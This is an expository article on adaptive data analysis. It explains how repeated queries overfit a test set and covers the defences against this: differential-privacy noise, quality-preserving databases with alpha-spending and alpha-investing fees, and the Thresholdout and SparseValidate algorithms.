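# Test sets that grow in rounds: budgets and prices that keep repeated evaluation valid

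## Why repeated testing makes a test set unreliable

A test set, or holdout, is data that the builders of a predictive model set aside while they build it and use only to measure how well it works. A model can fit its training data partly by picking up chance patterns in that data, so its score on them is too good. The test set gives an unbiased estimate of how the model will do on new cases from the same source, provided that nothing about the model depends on the test examples. This condition holds the first time anyone uses the test set, but it starts to fail as soon as a developer reads a score and changes the next model because of it.

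Developers routinely tune settings against the same holdout, and competitors resubmit to a leaderboard for months. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) studied this reuse mathematically, asking how many questions can be answered correctly from a sample of a given size when each question may depend on earlier answers. The field that grew from their paper, adaptive data analysis, has fairly complete answers for a fixed sample. It has also produced schemes that keep an evaluation service valid indefinitely by buying new test data in rounds and charging for answers.

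An organiser draws n labelled examples independently from a population and keeps them hidden on a server. A developer submits a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to each example, and the server returns the classifier's accuracy or error rate on the sample. The goal is to estimate its error rate on the population. A *statistical query* is a request for the population average of any function with values between 0 and 1, and a classifier's error rate is one such average. The *tolerance* τ is the largest error the organiser will accept in an answer. The *failure probability* β is the allowed chance that at least one answer is off by more than τ. A query is *adaptive* if the developer chose it based on earlier answers, and non-adaptive otherwise.

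### Queries that ignore the answers are cheap

Take a classifier that somebody wrote down before the organiser drew the test set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, puts the chance that its test score misses the population value by more than τ at no more than 2·exp(−2τ²n). For M such classifiers, the chance that at least one score misses is at most the sum of the separate chances. Statisticians call this step the union bound, and it gives

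2M·exp(−2τ²n).

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) write the guarantee for a competition leaderboard in this form. Setting the expression equal to β and solving for M gives (β/2)·exp(2τ²n) queries, which is exponential in n. Solving for n gives ln(2M/β)/(2τ²) examples, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

With τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a thousand test examples are enough for about 12 million classifiers, and two thousand are enough for several quadrillion. Halving τ to 0.05 reduces the number that a thousand examples can cover to three, so the required sample size depends far more on the tolerance than on the number of classifiers. For a given tolerance, though, once the sample is moderately large, the organiser has practically no need to count classifiers.

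All of this assumes that the list of classifiers is independent of the sample. The developer may pick them badly, at random, or maliciously, as long as no test score influences the choice.

### A thousand coin tosses

The following attack removes only that independence. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, independent of the examples, so every classifier is right on exactly half of new cases. The test set has n = 1,000 examples. The developer submits k = 1,000 classifiers that also guess by coin toss, and reads their scores.

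Each score is near 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 1.6 percentage points. About half the classifiers score slightly below 50%, and the developer flips all their predictions, which moves their scores slightly above it. After the flips, a typical classifier is right on a fraction 1/2 + 1/√(2πn) of the test examples, or 51.3%. The extra 1.3 points come entirely from chance agreement with these particular thousand labels.

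Now the developer combines the classifiers into a single one that predicts whatever the majority of them predict. For any one test example, the k votes are independent and each is right with probability 1/2 + 1/√(2πn). The expected number of right votes exceeds k/2 by k/√(2πn), while the standard deviation of the count is √k/2. Dividing the one by the other gives √(2k/(πn)), and so the majority is right with probability of about

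Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For k = n this is Φ(0.80), or 79%. On new examples the votes are still coin tosses, flipped or not, and the majority is right half the time. The server reports 79% for a classifier that is worth 50%.

Far fewer than a thousand submissions can make a test set unreliable. When the number of submissions k is small compared with the number of test examples n, the false gain is close to √(k/n)/π, so it passes a tolerance of τ once k reaches about π²τ²n. For τ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, that is roughly 100 submissions. The same test set could have evaluated 12 million fixed classifiers. Doubling the test set only doubles the number of submissions an attacker needs. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) states the general result that plain test-set averages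 are guaranteed to be accurate for M adaptive queries only if n is of order M/τ².

The random classifiers were chosen without using the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them, and their scores were accurate. Only the last query, the majority vote, was adaptive. The union bound fails for it because it is one of 2^1000 possible classifiers, one for each pattern of flips, and the scores determined the pattern. A valid bound would have to cover every classifier that the developer *might* have submitted had the sample come out differently, and 2^1000 is far too large for the factor exp(−20) that a thousand examples provide at this tolerance to offset. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call such hidden multiplicity the "garden of forking paths".

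Blum and Hardt analyse a variant of this attack that discards the losing classifiers instead of flipping them. They prove that its gain is of the same order, √(k/n), and show that rounding is a poor defence, because the attack works whenever the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n. The competition platform Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which would begin to matter only for test sets of more than ten billion examples. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the public leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 random labels. The attacker's public score improved steadily, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed near one half.

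Honest developers who never submit random guesses can still overfit a test set by selecting and combining what scored well on it. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 attributes, none of them related to the label. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign in each, then built a simple classifier from the strongest. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. Overfitting on real leaderboards can be much milder (Blum and Hardt found little in the one Kaggle competition they examined), but such results don't let an organiser guarantee that future scores will be valid.

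The organiser also can't simply forbid adaptive queries. Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues (2018) consider the options in *The Everlasting Database*. Collecting all queries and answering them together at the end works, but developers want feedback sooner, and any later query would need a new dataset. Per-user limits fail when people open extra accounts or work in groups. Published results also leak information even when nobody means to cheat, and nobody can tell from inspecting a submitted model whether an earlier score influenced it.

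### A fresh sample for every query

*Data splitting* avoids this problem by never using an example twice. The organiser answers each query on a fresh sample, and the analysis needs only Hoeffding's inequality. The developer may look at every earlier score, because those scores carry no information about the unused examples.

To keep the total failure probability at β, the organiser allows each of the M queries a share of β/M. Each then needs ln(2M/β)/(2τ²) examples, and the whole sequence needs

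M·ln(2M/β)/(2τ²).

For a thousand queries at τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, splitting needs 530 examples per query, or 530,000 in all. If the queries were non-adaptive, the same 530 examples would be enough for all of them. Splitting, the baseline that more sophisticated schemes have to beat, treats every query as adaptive, even those from developers who never looked at a score.

### Why private answers limit overfitting

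The cleverer schemes borrow a tool from a different problem, the release of statistics about people without exposure of any one person's record. A randomised algorithm is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if, for any two datasets that differ in a single data point, and for any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[output in O on one dataset] ≤ e^ε · Pr[output in O on the other] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, replacing one data point barely changes the distribution of the output. Here the data points are test examples, which don't need to stay confidential, but the guarantee is useful because it keeps the answers from depending much on any single example.

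This helps because privacy limits how much any one test example x can affect the submitted classifier. The developer reads private answers from a test set that includes x and then submits a classifier. Overfitting means that the classifier does better on x than it would on a new example. If the whole exchange were run again with another random example in place of x, the resulting classifier would not depend on x, so its expected score on x would equal its expected population score. Privacy makes the classifiers from the two runs almost identical in distribution, so the expected score on x in the original run can differ from the expected population score by at most about e^ε − 1 + δ. The same bound holds for each of the n test examples, and hence for their average.

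The argument holds however the developer chooses classifiers. Differential privacy is preserved under *post-processing*, which means that anything computed from private outputs, without further access to the data, is equally private. If the answers are the developer's only access to the test set, every classifier the developer later submits is a private function of that set, whether it comes from honest tuning or the majority-vote attack.

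So far the argument controls only the expected amount of overfitting, a piece of folklore that Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, trace to the computer scientist Frank McSherry. An organiser needs more, namely that all M answers are right at once with high probability. Results that supply this go by the name of *transfer theorems*. Dwork and colleagues proved the first, Bassily and colleagues sharpened it, and Jung and colleagues found a shorter proof with better constants. In their version, suppose that an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private and that, except with probability β₀, all its answers lie within τ₀ of the plain test-set averages. Then for any positive numbers c and d, all its answers lie within

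τ₀ + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the population values, except with probability β₀/c + δ/d.

The proof has two steps. For the first, suppose that after the exchange ends, someone draws a replacement test set from those that could have produced the same record of queries and answers, each with its probability given that record. The replacement is statistically equivalent to the original, so the answers must be close to its averages too. That can happen reliably only if each answer is close to the mean over all possible replacements. The second step uses privacy. Because the record depends so little on any one example, the mean over replacements cannot be far from the population value. Adding the two distances gives the theorem.

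Both conditions are necessary for a useful result. A server that returns exact averages has τ₀ = 0 but no privacy. Replying 0.5 to every query would give perfect privacy, but the answers would be useless. The organiser has to choose a point between these extremes.

### Noise, composition and the n² rule

The standard way to choose that point is to add random noise. Replacing one of n examples changes the average of a function with values between 0 and 1 by at most 1/n. If the server adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ much larger than 1/n, the answer has almost the same distribution before and after the replacement, so one answer reveals very little about which dataset produced it. For a large test set, 1/n is so small that σ can be well above it and still well below the tolerance.

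Each further answer reveals a little more. The rules for adding up these losses go under the name of *composition*, and the total that an organiser allows for one dataset is its *privacy budget*. The important fact is that the losses partly cancel. Any given noisy answer may happen to point towards the true dataset or towards its neighbour, so the accumulated evidence behaves like a random walk with a slight drift, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps. Jung and colleagues use the exact statement for Gaussian noise. With ρ = M/(2n²σ²), a sequence of M answers is (ε, δ)-private for

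ε = ρ + 2·√(ρ·ln(√(πρ)/δ)).

For small ρ the square-root term dominates, and ε is about √M/(nσ) times a logarithmic factor. The transfer theorem requires both the noise and ε to be at most about τ. With σ ≈ τ, the condition on ε becomes √M/(nτ) ≲ τ. Up to logarithmic factors, M can therefore be as large as n²τ⁴, or equivalently, n must be at least √M/τ². For a given tolerance, n test examples are enough for on the order of n² adaptive queries, whereas plain averages allow only on the order of n.

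The constants make this result somewhat less impressive. The last column below shows the Gaussian bound of Jung and colleagues for τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, with the noise level tuned to each M. The other columns come from the two Hoeffding formulas.

| Queries (M) | Non-adaptive, one shared sample | Adaptive, data splitting | Adaptive, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 415 | 41,500 | about 80,000 |
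| 1,000 | 530 | 530,000 | about 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 645 | 6.45 million | about 930,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 875 | 875 million | about 10 million |

Plain splitting needs less data than adding noise for the first 300 queries or so. After that, adding noise needs less, and its advantage keeps growing. Under the earlier transfer theorems, noise beat splitting only on far larger datasets, which Jung and colleagues give as a major reason why the theory had had so little effect on practice. Protection against adaptivity still takes far more data, and at a thousand queries the requirement in the last column is about 500 times the non-adaptive one.

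*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the randomness is necessary against an analyst with unlimited computing power, who can force any deterministic server into an error above 0.1 after only about n·log n queries. The attack is easiest to see for a server that uses only a query's values on the test examples. The analyst lists every test set consistent with the answers so far and works out what the server would reply for each. There is always a query for which any acceptable reply rules out a constant fraction of the list. Repeating this soon isolates the true test set, and the analyst can then force a large error with a query that overfits to it. Against analysts with realistic computing power, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, a deterministic server can extract a few random bits from its own sample, stretch them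 into pseudorandom noise, and again answer about n² queries.

### The square root is a floor

In the worst case, no method can accurately answer more than order n² adaptive queries, the number that adding noise already allows. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, showed that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, the basis of most cryptography), no computationally efficient server can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to order n², which Gaussian noise achieves. They also proved a version without any assumption about computing power, for data whose dimension is of order n² or more. Under these conditions, answering M adaptive queries accurately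 requires on the order of √M test examples, whatever the server does.

The bound has an exception when the data have few enough possible values, because slower algorithms can then answer a number of adaptive queries that is nearly exponential in n. Their running time grows with the number of possible data points, which is exponential in the number of attributes, so they are of little use for images or text.

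The upper and lower bounds on the number of examples both grow with √M, but they also depend on the tolerance τ, and there they differ. Adding noise requires about √M/τ² examples, while the general lower bound is √M/τ. At a tolerance of 0.1, the gap is at most a factor of about ten, ignoring constants and logarithms. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, describe closing it as an important open question. The two bounds already agree for servers whose answers must also stay close to the test-set averages, as Gaussian answers do, so any improvement on noise would have to come from a different kind of algorithm.

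These results assume a worst-case analyst, so a scheme could still charge less for harmless queries than for harmful ones. But no fixed test set can last for ever. Every formula in this section depends on the number of queries M, which the organiser must know before choosing n or σ, and an evaluation service has no natural last query. Adaptive developers exhaust a sample of n examples after about n² queries. Non-adaptive developers eventually exhaust it too, because 2M·exp(−2τ²n) exceeds any β if M keeps growing. At some point the organiser must buy new data, which somebody has to pay for. The failure probability must also cover an endless sequence of datasets, each of which adds its own chance of error.

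## Quality-preserving databases: paying for each hypothesis test with new samples

The first scheme that charged users in data came from computational biology, where many research groups run statistical tests on one shared collection of samples. *The quality preserving database* (Aharoni, Neuvirth and Rosset, 2011) uses the example of a repository of HIV samples for treatment research. Each user pays for a test with new samples, or with the money to collect them, so that later users can still detect real effects. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (Aharoni and Rosset, 2013) describes the algorithm in full and adds a way to lower the fees.

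### Why later tests get weaker

A hypothesis test starts from a *null hypothesis*, for instance that a mutation makes no difference to how patients respond to a drug. The researcher rejects this hypothesis when the data would be very unlikely if it were true. The *significance level* is the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. *Power* is the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when there is a real effect of a stated size. With a fixed number of samples, lowering the significance level also lowers the power. The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false rejection in a series of tests, so it corresponds to the failure probability β of an evaluation server.

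*Alpha-spending*, an idea that Cook, Dubey and Lee (2024), in *Cost-Aware Generalized α-Investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, trace to the statistician John Tukey, controls this rate for a series of any length. The manager of the database starts with a total α, say 0.05, gives test j a level α_j, and deducts it from the remaining "wealth" W:

W(j) = W(j−1) − α_j.

If W never becomes negative, the levels add up to at most α, and by the union bound so does the family-wise error rate.

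On a fixed dataset, controlling false positives across successive tests makes it harder for later tests to detect real effects. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, simulated 100 successive tests for correlations that did not exist. Without correction, there was almost always at least one false positive. Alpha-spending, which gave each test half of the remaining error budget, kept the chance of any false positive below 5%. But it left the tenth test with a significance level of only 0.00005, and when the simulation included real effects, the procedure missed more of them if they came late in the series. Thompson and colleagues conclude that open datasets cannot combine a stable false positive rate, unrestricted access and no penalty for those who share their data; the quality-preserving database gives up unrestricted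 access.

### One request, step by step

Aharoni and Rosset explain the fee with an example of two researchers. Researcher A wants to run a one-sided z-test on the mean of a quantity with a known standard deviation of 10. To have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 1 at level 0.05, A needs 857 samples, which is how many the database holds. But researcher B has just run a test at level 0.001, which leaves A only 0.049. At that level A needs 863 samples for the same power, so B has to pay for the six extra samples.

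Six samples compensate only the next user, while B's test has reduced the wealth for everybody who comes later. The full scheme therefore sets fees by a rule that works for an endless series:

1. The user states the test statistic, the assumptions about the data, the effect size of interest and the desired power. The user chooses neither the level nor the number of samples.
2. From these the manager works out L(n), the significance level at which the test reaches the desired power with n samples. More samples allow a lower level, so L falls as n grows.
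3. The manager finds the smallest whole number c for which L(n + c) ≤ W·(1 − q^c). Here n is the current number of samples, W is the remaining wealth, and q is a constant slightly below 1 that the manager fixed at the start.
4. The user pays for c new samples. The manager adds them to the database and runs the test on all n + c samples at level W·(1 − q^c).
5. The wealth falls to W·q^c, and the user learns whether the test rejected the null hypothesis.

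Contributing more samples lowers the level the test needs and raises the level the manager can grant, so a suitable c always exists. Each contribution of c samples multiplies the wealth by q^c, so a database that started with n₀ samples has wealth α·q^(n−n₀) at size n. This never reaches zero, however many tests people run.

The fee also stays bounded for any request whose L(n) is at most b·q^n for some constant b. The level needed then shrinks at least as fast as the wealth, and the fee, before rounding up to a whole sample, never exceeds

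ln(1 + b·q^n₀/α) / ln(1/q).

Aharoni and Rosset call this property *stability*. A second property, *fairness*, means that an easier request never costs more than a harder one made at the same moment. Stability may not hold for small effects, because L falls slowly for them. With q = 0.999, the bound covers z-tests only for effects above about 0.045 standard deviations. Users can still test for smaller effects, and error control still holds, but the fees for those tests may grow with time.

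In *Quality preserving and everlasting databases*, Rosset describes how the user and the manager would in practice negotiate over effect size, power and cost in samples, any two of which determine the third. The user never sees a p-value. *Novel statistical tools for management of public databases facilitate community-wide replicability*, by Rosset, Aharoni and Neuvirth, proposes such a database for replicating findings from genome-wide association studies, which look for links between a disease and about a million genetic variants. Researchers on type 2 diabetes, for example, could pool data from 500 patients and 500 healthy people in a hidden database. A group that had found ten suspicious variants in its own data would then submit only those ten for testing. Rosset estimates that a group would contribute fewer than five samples for a replication, whereas it would need hundreds if it collected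 its own.

### How the error schedule sets the fee

The stability theorem only gives an upper limit on the fee. The rate at which fees change follows from a short derivation, which starts from the standard sample-size formula for a one-sided z-test. Let Δ be the effect size, σ the standard deviation, and z(p) the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. Test j then needs

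n_j = (σ/Δ)²·(z(α_j) + z(1 − power))²

samples. For small p, z(p)² is close to 2·ln(1/p), so n_j grows like 2(σ/Δ)²·ln(1/α_j). The sample size depends on the *logarithm* of the level, and the fee is the increase in n_j from one test to the next.

Suppose first that the level halves with each test, so α_j = α/2^j. Then ln(1/α_j) rises by ln 2 per test, so the database has to grow linearly with the number of tests, and the fee settles at a constant 2·ln 2·(σ/Δ)² new samples per test.

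Now suppose that the levels shrink like 1/j². With α_j = 6α/(π²j²) they again add up to α, but ln(1/α_j) now grows only like 2·ln j. The sample size then grows like 4(σ/Δ)²·ln j, and the fee falls like 4(σ/Δ)²/j. The exact formula, for an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, 90% power and α = 0.05, gives these numbers:

| Test number j | Levels halve: samples needed | Levels halve: next fee | Levels fall like 1/j²: samples needed | Levels fall like 1/j²: next fee |
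|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 | 190 | 1,000 | 380 |
| 10 | 2,680 | 173 | 2,220 | 49 |
| 100 | 16,960 | 153 | 3,370 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 148,000 | 143 | 4,490 | 0.5 |

Halving the level for each new test requires fewer samples only at the very start, because it gives early tests high levels and leaves later ones with levels so small that each needs a much larger database than the last. A schedule that shrinks as slowly as possible while keeping a finite sum is not necessarily best for early users, but in the long run a polynomial schedule needs far fewer samples than a geometric one such as halving.

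The pricing rule of the quality-preserving database can produce either pattern, depending on the tests that people request. If every user makes the same request and L(n) falls in proportion to q^n, each user contributes the same c samples and gets the same fraction of the remaining wealth, so the levels fall geometrically. Rosset illustrates the scheme with this case, using levels of 0.025, 0.0125 and 0.00625 and a fee of 100 samples each time. If L(n) instead falls like q^(2n), the required fraction of the wealth is proportional to q^(2n)/q^n = q^n. For small c, the fraction 1 − q^c is about c·ln(1/q), so the fee is also proportional to q^n. If the database grows by this amount with each test, its size after j tests is about ln j/ln(1/q), up to a constant. The fee then falls like 1/j, and the levels fall like 1/j².

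Aharoni and Rosset's simulations are consistent with this. They ran 100 requests for t-tests with 95% power to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, starting from 2,000 samples with q = 0.999. In the long run, the logarithm of the level such a test needs falls about five times as fast as the logarithm of q^n. The simulated fees declined gradually, which Aharoni and Rosset also attribute to the levels decaying faster than the rule assumes. For the equivalent z-test, the rule sets the first fee at 42 samples and the hundredth at three or four. All 100 tests together add about 1,000 samples to the database, fewer than the 1,083 a researcher would need for a single such test on separate data at level 0.05. Woodworth and colleagues later chose a price that falls at the same rate, 1/i for query number i, for the ordinary queries in their scheme.

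### Earning error budget back

Alpha-spending only ever reduces the wealth. Foster and Stine, in *Alpha-Investing*, let researchers earn some of it back by making discoveries. To do so they replace the family-wise error rate with a weaker criterion, the *marginal false discovery rate*. If R is the number of rejections and V the number of false ones, the version that Aharoni and Rosset use is

E(V) / (E(R) + 1 − α),

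where E denotes the expected value. Keeping this ratio below α allows more false rejections as the number of discoveries grows.

The wealth starts at α(1 − α). A test at level a lowers it by a/(1 − a) if it fails to reject and raises it by α if it rejects. These rules control the ratio because the expected value of αR − V − W never drops below its starting value of −α(1 − α). If the null hypothesis is true, the test rejects with probability a, and a rejection changes the quantity by α − 1 − α = −1. Otherwise the quantity rises by a/(1 − a), so the average change is zero. If the null hypothesis is false, the quantity either stays the same or rises. Because W is never negative, E(V) is at most α·(E(R) + 1 − α).

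Foster and Stine's rule does not fit the database's pricing formula, which deducts each test's level from the wealth. Aharoni and Rosset therefore devised a variant that deducts the level α_j for every test and adds α after every rejection. In the simulation above, where one null hypothesis in ten was false, the rewards cut the average fee to less than a third after 41 tests. A more optimistic version keeps the rewards in a separate pool and uses them to raise each test's level without raising the fee, in proportion to the share of tests that have rejected so far. Its fee dropped to zero after the first discovery and usually stayed there. From the 78th test on, it was zero in all 1,000 runs.

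The versions with lower fees made more errors. All three versions made the same 9.68 true discoveries on average, because the users had specified the power. False rejections averaged 0.029 per run with plain alpha-spending, 0.063 with rewards and 0.116 with the optimistic version. For a research community, the lower fees may be well worth about one false discovery in a hundred. A test set organiser who has promised that *every* answer will be accurate can't accept that rate, because good answers to other queries don't make up for a wrong one.

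Rewards can also distort how people test. Cook and colleagues describe "piggybacking", in which a researcher builds up wealth on hypotheses that are easy to reject and then spends it on doubtful ones. In one of their simulations, 99% of the first 100 effects were real but only 5% of the next 100. Aharoni and Rosset's reward-maximising rule made eight false rejections after the change. Cook and colleagues propose choosing the stake and the sample size together so that a test leaves the expected wealth unchanged. Their rule avoided those errors.

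### When earlier results suggest the next test

The argument for alpha-investing took the level a to be the chance of a false rejection *given everything that had happened before*. Aharoni and Rosset state this as an assumption, and they expect it to hold approximately when different groups study different aspects of the data. Alpha-spending needs a weaker assumption because the union bound allows any correlation between the tests, but it still requires that nobody chose the tests based on the data. Because the manager reuses all the old samples in every test, a hypothesis that an earlier result suggested may have a higher chance of a false rejection than its nominal level.

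Dwork and colleagues rejected these sequential procedures for their own problem on this ground, because they wanted to place no restrictions on the analyst. Rosset likewise says the methods "do not deal with adaptive tests".

Telling users only whether a test rejected does limit what they can learn. The derivation above gives a rough idea of how many samples full protection by the union bound would require. As with the majority-vote attack, the bound would have to cover every test that a user might have chosen, here up to 2^(j−1) after j − 1 yes-or-no answers, and the manager would have to divide the level for test j among them. The levels would then shrink at least geometrically, and at the effect size in the table every test would require about 140 new samples or more, however many users had contributed samples before. A server that reports accuracy scores reveals more per query than a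 yes-or-no answer, so the same protection would require even more samples.

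## Thresholdout: a fixed test set with a budget for overfitting

The count of 2^(j−1) possible histories assumes that each answer could as easily have been yes as no. If nearly all answers are the same, far fewer histories are possible. A thousand yes-or-no answers can form 2^1000 patterns, but fewer than 3 × 10^23 of those contain ten or fewer yeses. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, present two algorithms that benefit from such one-sided answers, of which Thresholdout is the better known.

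In Thresholdout, the organiser publishes an open set S, which developers may use however they like, and keeps a test set T of n examples on the server. For each query, the server compares the average on S with the average on T. If the two roughly agree, the server returns the average on S, which anybody could have computed. It releases a number computed from T only when they disagree, and an *overfitting budget* B limits how often that can happen.

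### One query, step by step

The organiser chooses a threshold θ, a noise scale σ and the budget B. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero. A draw with scale s exceeds x in absolute value with probability exp(−x/s).

1. At the start, the server adds Laplace noise with scale 2σ to θ and keeps the resulting noisy threshold to itself.
2. When a query arrives, the server checks the budget. If B is below 1, it refuses to answer.
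3. Otherwise it computes the query's averages on S and on T and takes the gap between them. It also draws new Laplace noise with scale 4σ and adds it to the noisy threshold.
4. If the gap does not exceed this sum, the server returns the average on S, without noise, and the budget stays as it is.
5. If the gap does exceed it, the server returns the average on T plus Laplace noise with scale σ. It then lowers B by one and draws new noise for the threshold, as in step 1.

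For a tolerance of τ = 0.1, the proof uses θ = 3τ/4 = 0.075. If a classifier is right on 88% of S and 84% of T, Thresholdout returns 88%. If it is right on 99% of S and 84% of T, Thresholdout returns a value very close to 84% and the budget falls by one.

The majority-vote attack from the first section fails against this server. Suppose that S and T have 1,000 examples each and that every label is set by a coin toss. A random classifier's two scores differ by more than 7.5 percentage points only about once in 1,250 cases, so the server reports the score on S for nearly all of the developer's thousand random classifiers. After the flips, the majority vote is right on 79% of S but only about half of T. The server detects this gap and reports roughly 50%.

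A more determined developer can force the server to reveal test scores. One way is to take a random classifier and correct its predictions on S, which raises its score there to 100% and leaves its score on T near 50%. The server then returns a slightly noisy test score, which is what the original attack needs. But each score uses up one unit of the budget, so the developer can collect only B of them.

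### Why agreement costs almost nothing

Even when the averages agree, the developer learns one bit about T, namely that the gap was small. If every such bit added to the privacy loss, the total would grow with the square root of the number of queries under the composition rules. Thresholdout avoids this with the *sparse vector technique*, a standard tool of differential privacy in which only the disagreements add to the loss.

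A run of agreeing queries ends when one disagrees. During the run, the developer receives only averages on S, so replacing an example in T cannot change which queries come next as long as they keep agreeing. With the server's noise for each agreeing query held fixed, the whole run happens if the noisy threshold is at least as large as the largest value of "gap minus noise" among those queries. Replacing one example in T moves each gap by at most 1/n, so it also moves this largest value by at most 1/n, however many queries the run contains.

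A shift of 1/n in Laplace noise with scale 2σ changes its probability density by a factor of at most exp(1/(2σn)). The query that ends the run can require a shift of 2/n in noise with scale 4σ, which contributes another factor of exp(1/(2σn)). Releasing the noisy average on T contributes exp(1/(σn)). One run and its final correction are therefore ε-differentially private with ε = 2/(σn), and B of them with

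ε = 2B/(σn).

ε does not depend on the number of agreeing queries. For large B, the square-root form of composition gives a smaller value, ε = √(32·B·ln(2/δ))/(σn), but requires allowing a small nonzero δ.

### How large the test set has to be

The organiser must also set a cap m on the total number of queries. Thresholdout guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the population value until B queries have arrived whose averages on S differ from their population values by more than τ/2.

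To prove this, Dwork and colleagues divide the tolerance into four parts. The threshold accounts for 3τ/4. The noise scale is small enough to keep the noise in the threshold below τ/24 and the noise for each query below τ/12. Privacy keeps the average on T within τ/8 of the population value. If the server returns the average on S, the error is at most the sum of the four parts, which is τ. If it catches a query, subtracting the three smaller parts from 3τ/4 shows that the average on S is at least τ/2 away from the population value, so only queries that overfit S use up the budget.

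In the original analysis, the number of test examples needed is of order

√B·ln^1.5(m)/τ².

The printed theorem has a smaller logarithmic factor, but the lemma behind it gives this one. One factor of ln(m) comes from the noise. The largest of m Laplace draws is about ln(m) times their scale, so σ must be about τ/ln(m), and the privacy loss is inversely proportional to σ. The remaining √ln(m) comes from the union bound. Dwork and colleagues apply a transfer theorem to each of the m queries separately, allowing each a failure probability of β/(2m). δ must therefore shrink roughly like 1/m, and ε contains the factor √ln(2/δ).

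Woodworth and colleagues remove the second factor and get a bound of order

√B·ln(m)/τ².

The proof uses the "monitor technique" of Bassily and colleagues. After the exchange, an imaginary monitor who knows the true population values picks the query whose answer has the largest error. The monitor never looks at the test data, so by post-processing this choice is as private as the answers were. Applying the transfer theorem once, to that query, shows that its answer is accurate, and no other answer has a larger error. The failure probability therefore no longer has to be divided by m. For a given test set and budget, and ignoring constants, the number of queries allowed rises from exp((nτ²/√B)^(2/3)) to exp(nτ²/√B).

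Woodworth and colleagues also show that if S is a random sample of n examples from the population, then, except with probability β, the server never catches a non-adaptive query, which here means one that depends on neither the answers nor S.

### Counting histories instead of adding noise

The second algorithm, SparseValidate, adds no noise. A developer can submit any yes-or-no question about the test set, such as whether a classifier's average on T differs from its average on S by more than 3τ/4. The server answers truthfully until it has answered m questions or has answered yes B times. With at most B yeses, there are no more than about m^B possible sequences of answers, and a union bound over the queries that could follow each sequence requires a test set of order B·ln(m)/τ².

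This grows with B instead of √B, so for large budgets Thresholdout should need less data. SparseValidate also doesn't provide a corrected value when a query fails. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping a separate dataset for the corrections. If the organiser uses a fresh sample for each correction, the corrections reveal nothing about T, and only B of the m queries need such a sample.

When the constants are included, the simpler algorithm needs far fewer examples at moderate budgets. In the analysis by Woodworth and colleagues, Thresholdout needs the smaller of 768·B·ln(4m/β)/τ² examples and the square-root bound. At τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the square-root bound is smaller only for budgets above about 80,000. The table compares the resulting sizes with those from the first section. The SparseValidate column includes the fresh samples for corrections.

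| Queries (m) | Budget (B) | SparseValidate with fresh corrections | Thresholdout | Gaussian noise | Data splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 8.7 million | 270,000 | 530,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 310,000 | 87 million | 270,000 | 530,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 105,000 | 14 million | 10 million | 875 million |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 860,000 | 140 million | 10 million | 875 million |

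Gaussian noise and data splitting have no overfitting budget, so their figures hold even if every query is harmful. The Thresholdout figures use older transfer theorems than the Gaussian ones, and a newer analysis would probably reduce them substantially. With the current figures, Thresholdout guarantees less than data splitting for the same amount of data until m is roughly 1,600 times B.

### The experiment with random labels

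Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on the simulated analyst from the first section, who had 10,000 examples in each set and 10,000 useless attributes. The analyst keeps an attribute if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and a size of at least 1/√n in each, which is one standard deviation of the correlation that arises by chance. The classifier takes the k kept attributes with the strongest correlations on S, multiplies each by the sign of its correlation, and predicts the sign of their sum.

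A short calculation explains the score of 63% with an ordinary test set and k = 500, which was the average of 100 runs. About 32% of the attributes pass the filter on S by chance, and 16% of those also pass on T with the right sign, which leaves about 500 of the 10,000. A chance correlation that exceeds one standard deviation averages 1.53 standard deviations. The sum of 500 such attributes therefore has the right sign on a test example with probability

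Φ(1.53·√(500/10,000)) = Φ(0.34),

which is 63%.

In the second version of the experiment, the analyst could consult T only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04 and a noise level of 0.01. The noise was Gaussian instead of Laplace, because Gaussian noise produces large values less often. The score Thresholdout reported was off by at most about four percentage points, and the classifier's actual score on T showed essentially no overfitting. The four-point error comes from the threshold, because the server returns the score on S when the scores on S and T are less than 0.04 apart, so the analyst sees a slightly inflated score.

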